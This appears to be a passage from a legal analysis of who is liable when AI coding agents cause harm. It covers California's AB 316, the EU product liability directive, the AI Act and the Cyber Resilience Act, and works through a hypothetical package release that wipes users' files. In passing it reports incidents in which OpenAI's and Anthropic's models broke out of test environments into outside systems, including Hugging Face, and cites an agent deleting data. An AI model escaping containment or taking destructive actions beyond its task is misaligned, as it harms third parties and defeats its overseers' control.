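Legislatures could give AI agents legal personality, as they did for corporations. The Senate analysis quotes a warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that this might let companies profit from AI systems while avoiding liability for the harm those systems cause. A company could shift blame to an agent that has legal personality but no assets to pay damages.

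In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

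The *Moffatt* ruling is useful mainly for its reasoning, because the tribunal handles small disputes, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the case was about bad advice rather than a software release. *Garcia* and *Mobley* don't concern releases either. A more relevant case may be under way, since Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

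### California's AB 316

California has now ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, and the section took effect in January 2026. It has three parts:

- **Definition.** Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system, with some level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A coding agent easily fits.
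- **The barred defence.** If somebody sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously.
- **What remains.** The defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that somebody else was partly at fault.

In the running example, the model developer and the product maker developed the AI, and the company and its programmer used it. None of the four can therefore defend themselves by arguing that the agent acted alone. npm could still make that argument because it neither developed nor used the agent, but it has no reason to.

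The section doesn't make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove negligence or another ground for liability, and a company that took every reasonable precaution can win.

TechNet, an association of technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They worried that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about an AI system, even evidence showing that something else had caused the harm. The Senate largely answered this objection on 2 September 2025, when it amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

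The barred defence, that the agent acted on its own, is hard to separate from foreseeability because both can depend on the same facts. Suppose that the agent, while fixing a bug, adds a clean-up step that deletes users' files. The company can argue that no reasonable company would have expected a bug fix to do that, but not that the agent decided to do it by itself. A judge would have to allow the foreseeability argument without letting the company use it to bring back the barred defence. The foreseeability argument also gets weaker with every published accident. After the PocketOS deletion and others like it, a company can hardly claim that nobody could have expected a coding agent to destroy data.

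Lawyers at Baker Botts think the section only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. The Senate analysis supports them, since it found no defendant who had succeeded with the argument. But it also relays the Senate appropriations committee's warning that removing a defence could encourage people to bring claims. The section probably changes few outcomes, but it could still encourage claims because it saves claimants the cost of fighting a defence that was likely to fail.

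### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write its requirements into their own laws. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after that date, and the old rules covered products placed on the market before it, so neither covered products first sold on 9 December itself. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

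#### Software as a product

The directive counts software as a product whether people install it, reach it through the cloud or pay for it as a service, so both the company's package and its web service can qualify. Information isn't a product, however, and the directive's introduction gives "the mere source code of software" as an example of information.

That phrase could complicate how the directive applies to npm packages, which often consist of source code that a computer runs directly. The company might argue that version 2.4.1 is only text. Courts will have to decide, but the better reading is that a package becomes more than mere source code when people install and run it, since the directive also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

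#### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it. A company that does any of these is still a manufacturer even if an agent wrote all the code. A florist who asks a build-and-publish platform for an order form may also be a manufacturer, since she has the software made and uses it in her business.

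The directive covers components, including the third-party packages that modern software contains. If a faulty package makes an app defective, an injured person can claim from the app's manufacturer, the package's manufacturer or both, and each can be liable for the full amount. Whoever pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law, but a small software company can protect itself by having the app's manufacturer waive that right in their contract.

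Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially. A volunteer who publishes a package on npm is therefore not liable under the directive, but a business that builds the package into its app is liable for the volunteer's mistakes. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the company in the running example. The company charges nothing for the package, but the directive also covers software that a business supplies free of charge in the course of its commercial activity. If the package helps to sell the web service, a court could well treat it as commercial.

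#### Updates and substantial modifications

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
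2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or raises the level of risk.

A company that has an agent adapt someone else's package can become responsible for that package. The company can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't change.

The same test can affect whether the new rules cover a release. Suppose the company first released its package in 2024 and publishes 2.4.1 in January 2027. If every version is a separate product, the new rules cover 2.4.1. If 2.4.1 is only an update to the 2024 product, they cover it only if the update is a substantial modification. A clean-up step that wipes files creates a new hazard, but it is less clear that a bug fix changes the package's performance, purpose or type. Claims about older software may therefore depend on this point for years.

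#### What damage counts

Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Damage | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Property used privately, or for both private and work purposes | Yes |
| Property used only for work | No |
| Data used only privately | Yes, including the cost of restoring it |
| Data used for work, even partly | No |
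| Leaked data | No, but data protection law may give a separate claim |
| Purely financial loss | No |

The directive treats property and data differently when they are used for both work and personal life. If a faulty program destroys a laptop that a freelancer uses for work and family life, the directive covers the laptop but not a spreadsheet on it that mixes household and business spending. EU lawmakers excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

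The manufacturer does not have to compensate someone who can restore deleted files from a backup at no cost. If version 2.4.1 had leaked passwords instead of deleting files, the people affected would have to seek compensation under data protection law.

#### How a claimant proves a defect

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, or as the law requires. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe. The directive's introduction also says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The result is much the same as under AB 316, although courts use a directive's introduction only to interpret its rules.

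The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which most people could not do without evidence held by the company. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For an agent's release, this could include the programmer's request, the tool calls and the record of who approved the upload. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

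The court must then presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence that it should have disclosed, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing fact is likely. A claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this.

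The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never logged its agent's actions has no log to disclose, so it might avoid the first presumption, while a more careful company has to hand over a damaging log. The third presumption should partly correct this, because missing records make the claimant's case harder to prove. A company without logs would also struggle to disprove anything the court presumed.

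#### Defences that no longer work

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect arose after they released the product. This defence fails if the defect was caused by a software update within the manufacturer's control or by the manufacturer's failure to supply a necessary security update.

An attack by an outsider doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person either. If an attacker had used a bug report to get the agent to add the deletion code, the company would still owe the full amount. It may owe less if the injured person was careless, for example by ignoring an update that would have prevented the damage.

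No contract can limit what an injured person may claim under the directive, so the warranty disclaimer in an open-source licence does not affect these claims. National laws cannot cap the amount either. Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. Most claims must also be brought within ten years of the product's first supply.

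A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A model developer might use this defence for a previously unknown kind of agent failure, but it would fail for a deletion bug that an ordinary test would have found. Member states may remove the defence for some products.

### Which countries are ready

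From 9 December, Germany's new product liability law covers apps, other software and AI systems, and lets consumers claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was late. Its draft law was open for comment until 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Januschewsky, who runs a small business in Austria and builds apps with Claude Code, argues that the new liability matters more to small software makers than the AI Act does. That is probably right for companies that use agents to write ordinary software, because the AI Act requires little of them.

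Missing the deadline matters to injured people because, under long-standing EU case law, a private person can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Austrian courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. But until parliament implements the directive, an Austrian who loses family photos to a faulty app update may have a weaker claim than a German who loses photos to the same update.

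### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and authorities enforce them with fines. The Act doesn't give injured people a claim for compensation, but it could help them indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product is defective.

The Act divides most duties between providers, which develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use an AI system in their work. In the running example, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the product maker is the provider of an AI system, and the company is a deployer. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) advises that any system using a large language model will almost certainly fall under the Act. The Act doesn't cover the package, because it is ordinary code, even though an AI system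 wrote it.

| Role | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of an AI system | Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Meet much stricter requirements if the system is high-risk | Depends on the type of system |
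| Deployer | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs | Same timetable as the high-risk rules |

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not writing and releasing ordinary business software, so the Act doesn't require a company to have a person approve such a release. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. A company in a high-risk field can check the consolidated text of July 2026 for the date that applies to it.

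A company that modifies a model can become its provider, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Giving a coding agent a list of house rules falls far below that threshold. But a company that builds a chatbot into its web service does become the provider of an AI system. For most such products, the duty that applies is to tell people they are talking to an AI, as *The EU AI Act for the Downstream Provider* notes.

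### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns agents that broke into outside systems. After the incidents came to light in the summer of 2026, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews reporting, says the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 14 October that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape.

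Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

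The companies might not be liable under the Act, because it has two research exemptions. One covers models and systems developed and used only for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to them.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would cover models that a company uses only internally, then tests them against the exemptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that companies can't assume that models they keep in-house are exempt. This matters in OpenAI's case because, according to its own report, an internal research model played the largest confirmed role in the break-in.

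The exemption for testing before release seems weaker for models that were already on sale when the tests took place. Anthropic's incidents involved both Claude Opus 4.7, which the company has sold, and an internal research model, so whether the exemption applies could differ between incidents. The Act also excludes tests in real-world conditions from the exemption. But its definition of such tests seems to describe a planned trial outside a laboratory, and an accidental internet connection doesn't clearly meet that definition.

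People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could also be treated as failures of risk assessment. A company that sells a powerful model has to assess and reduce the risks it poses, and poor containment during tests could be evidence that it didn't. This argument is more promising because it relies on a duty that comes with selling models, but it is less convincing for an internal model that the company never intended to sell.

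Reporting duties raise a similar problem. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the incident. Whether future incidents are reportable will matter a great deal to model developers but little to the company in the running example, which uses a finished product for ordinary work and can't call that work research.

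### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

A software maker may also have to report a bad release to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products, including apps and computer programs, to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines:

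| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month |

The planted diagnostic file may well have to be reported, especially if thieves had started to use the passwords. The case is less clear for a clean-up step that deletes files by mistake, because no attack is involved. It could still count as a severe incident if it undermined the product's ability to protect important data. A company that is unsure has good reason to send the early warning, because that takes far less work than explaining later why it didn't.

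The 24-hour reporting deadline is short for a company whose agent publishes at night and whose only maintainer is on holiday. Very small and small companies can't be fined under the Act for missing that first deadline, but they must still report. Like the product liability rules, the Act excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It covers a web service mainly where a product needs that service to work, so the company might have to report a fault in its package but not the same fault on its website.

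These reports create a dated record of what the company knew, though they don't compensate anyone. A claimant could later ask a court to order the company to disclose that record.

### Who would pay for the data that version 2.4.1 wiped

Suppose the company publishes version 2.4.1 in January 2027, and the agent's fix contains the faulty clean-up step. The programmer approved the upload without opening the package. Another business makes a photo-storage app that uses the package, and the app's next build automatically includes the new version. The app then deletes the only copies of a private person's family photos and of the client files of a wedding photographer who trades as a company.

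| Possible defendant | California, either victim | EU, private person | EU, photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Likely target, for negligence | Liable if it supplied the package commercially | National negligence law only |
| The programmer | Possible, but the employer normally pays | Not a manufacturer if an employee | Possible, but the employer normally pays |
| The app's maker | Negligence or contract | Strongest claim | Contract, within its limits |
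| Agent product maker | Negligence, hard to prove | Possible, untested | National negligence law, hard to prove |
| Model developer | Negligence, hard to prove | Possible, untested | National negligence law, hard to prove |
| npm | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

#### In California

Both victims would rely on the same rule, arguing that a careful company tests code that deletes files and checks what is in a package before releasing it. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. It could argue that the app's maker should have tested the new version before using it, and that the victims should have kept backups. If a court accepted either argument, it would divide the fault. For financial losses, California generally lets a claimant collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, so a small company could end up paying a larger one's share.

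The greater obstacle is that California courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial harm to a stranger. The victims would therefore argue that the files were their property and that the company's software destroyed them. A court might accept this argument for the files but still refuse to compensate the photographer for lost fees.

Victims suing the agent's makers would need to identify a careless decision by the makers, such as designing an approval prompt that hid what the package would do. The makers would reply that the programmer approved the upload and that the company chose to release without a second check. AB 316 allows both replies because they concern causation and other people's fault.

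npm would probably rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over material that other people post.

#### In the EU

The private person has a much easier case against the app's maker. An app for storing photos that deletes them in ordinary use is an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect. Lost photos are the typical result of such a defect. The claimant wouldn't need to know that an agent was involved. The app's maker couldn't avoid liability by relying on its terms of service or blaming the company, though it could try to recover the money from the company.

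The private person could also claim directly from the company as the manufacturer of a defective component. The company's best defence is that it supplied the package as open-source software outside any commercial activity. If that defence succeeds, the app's maker bears the loss alone.

A claim against the agent's makers is more speculative. The coding agent is software, and the directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product, not just its buyer. The claimant could argue that an agent which adds dangerous deletion code to a routine bug fix isn't as safe as people may expect. The agent's developer would be its manufacturer, and the model's developer would be a component supplier. They would answer that the agent produced only source code, which the company turned into a product. This answer is strong if the agent only wrote the code, but weaker if it also uploaded the package, because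 it then took an action as well as producing text. The agent must also have reached the market after 8 December 2026.

npm has little to fear. A platform can become liable if it leads consumers to believe that it supplies the product itself and then doesn't identify the real supplier within a month of a request. npm serves programmers, and its pages name the people who publish each package.

The private person might not receive much even if their claim succeeds. The law covers the cost of recovering the photos, but if nobody can recover them, their market value is close to zero. Compensation for distress depends on national law.

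The photographer's loss is easy to calculate because clients will want refunds, but the photographer trades as a company, and the directive gives companies no claim. It wouldn't cover client files even if the photographer traded as an individual. The photographer can still claim under the contract with the app's maker, which probably caps what the maker pays, or sue for negligence under national law, which requires proving who was careless. The directive's disclosure rules don't apply to a negligence claim, so the photographer may struggle to obtain the agent's logs.
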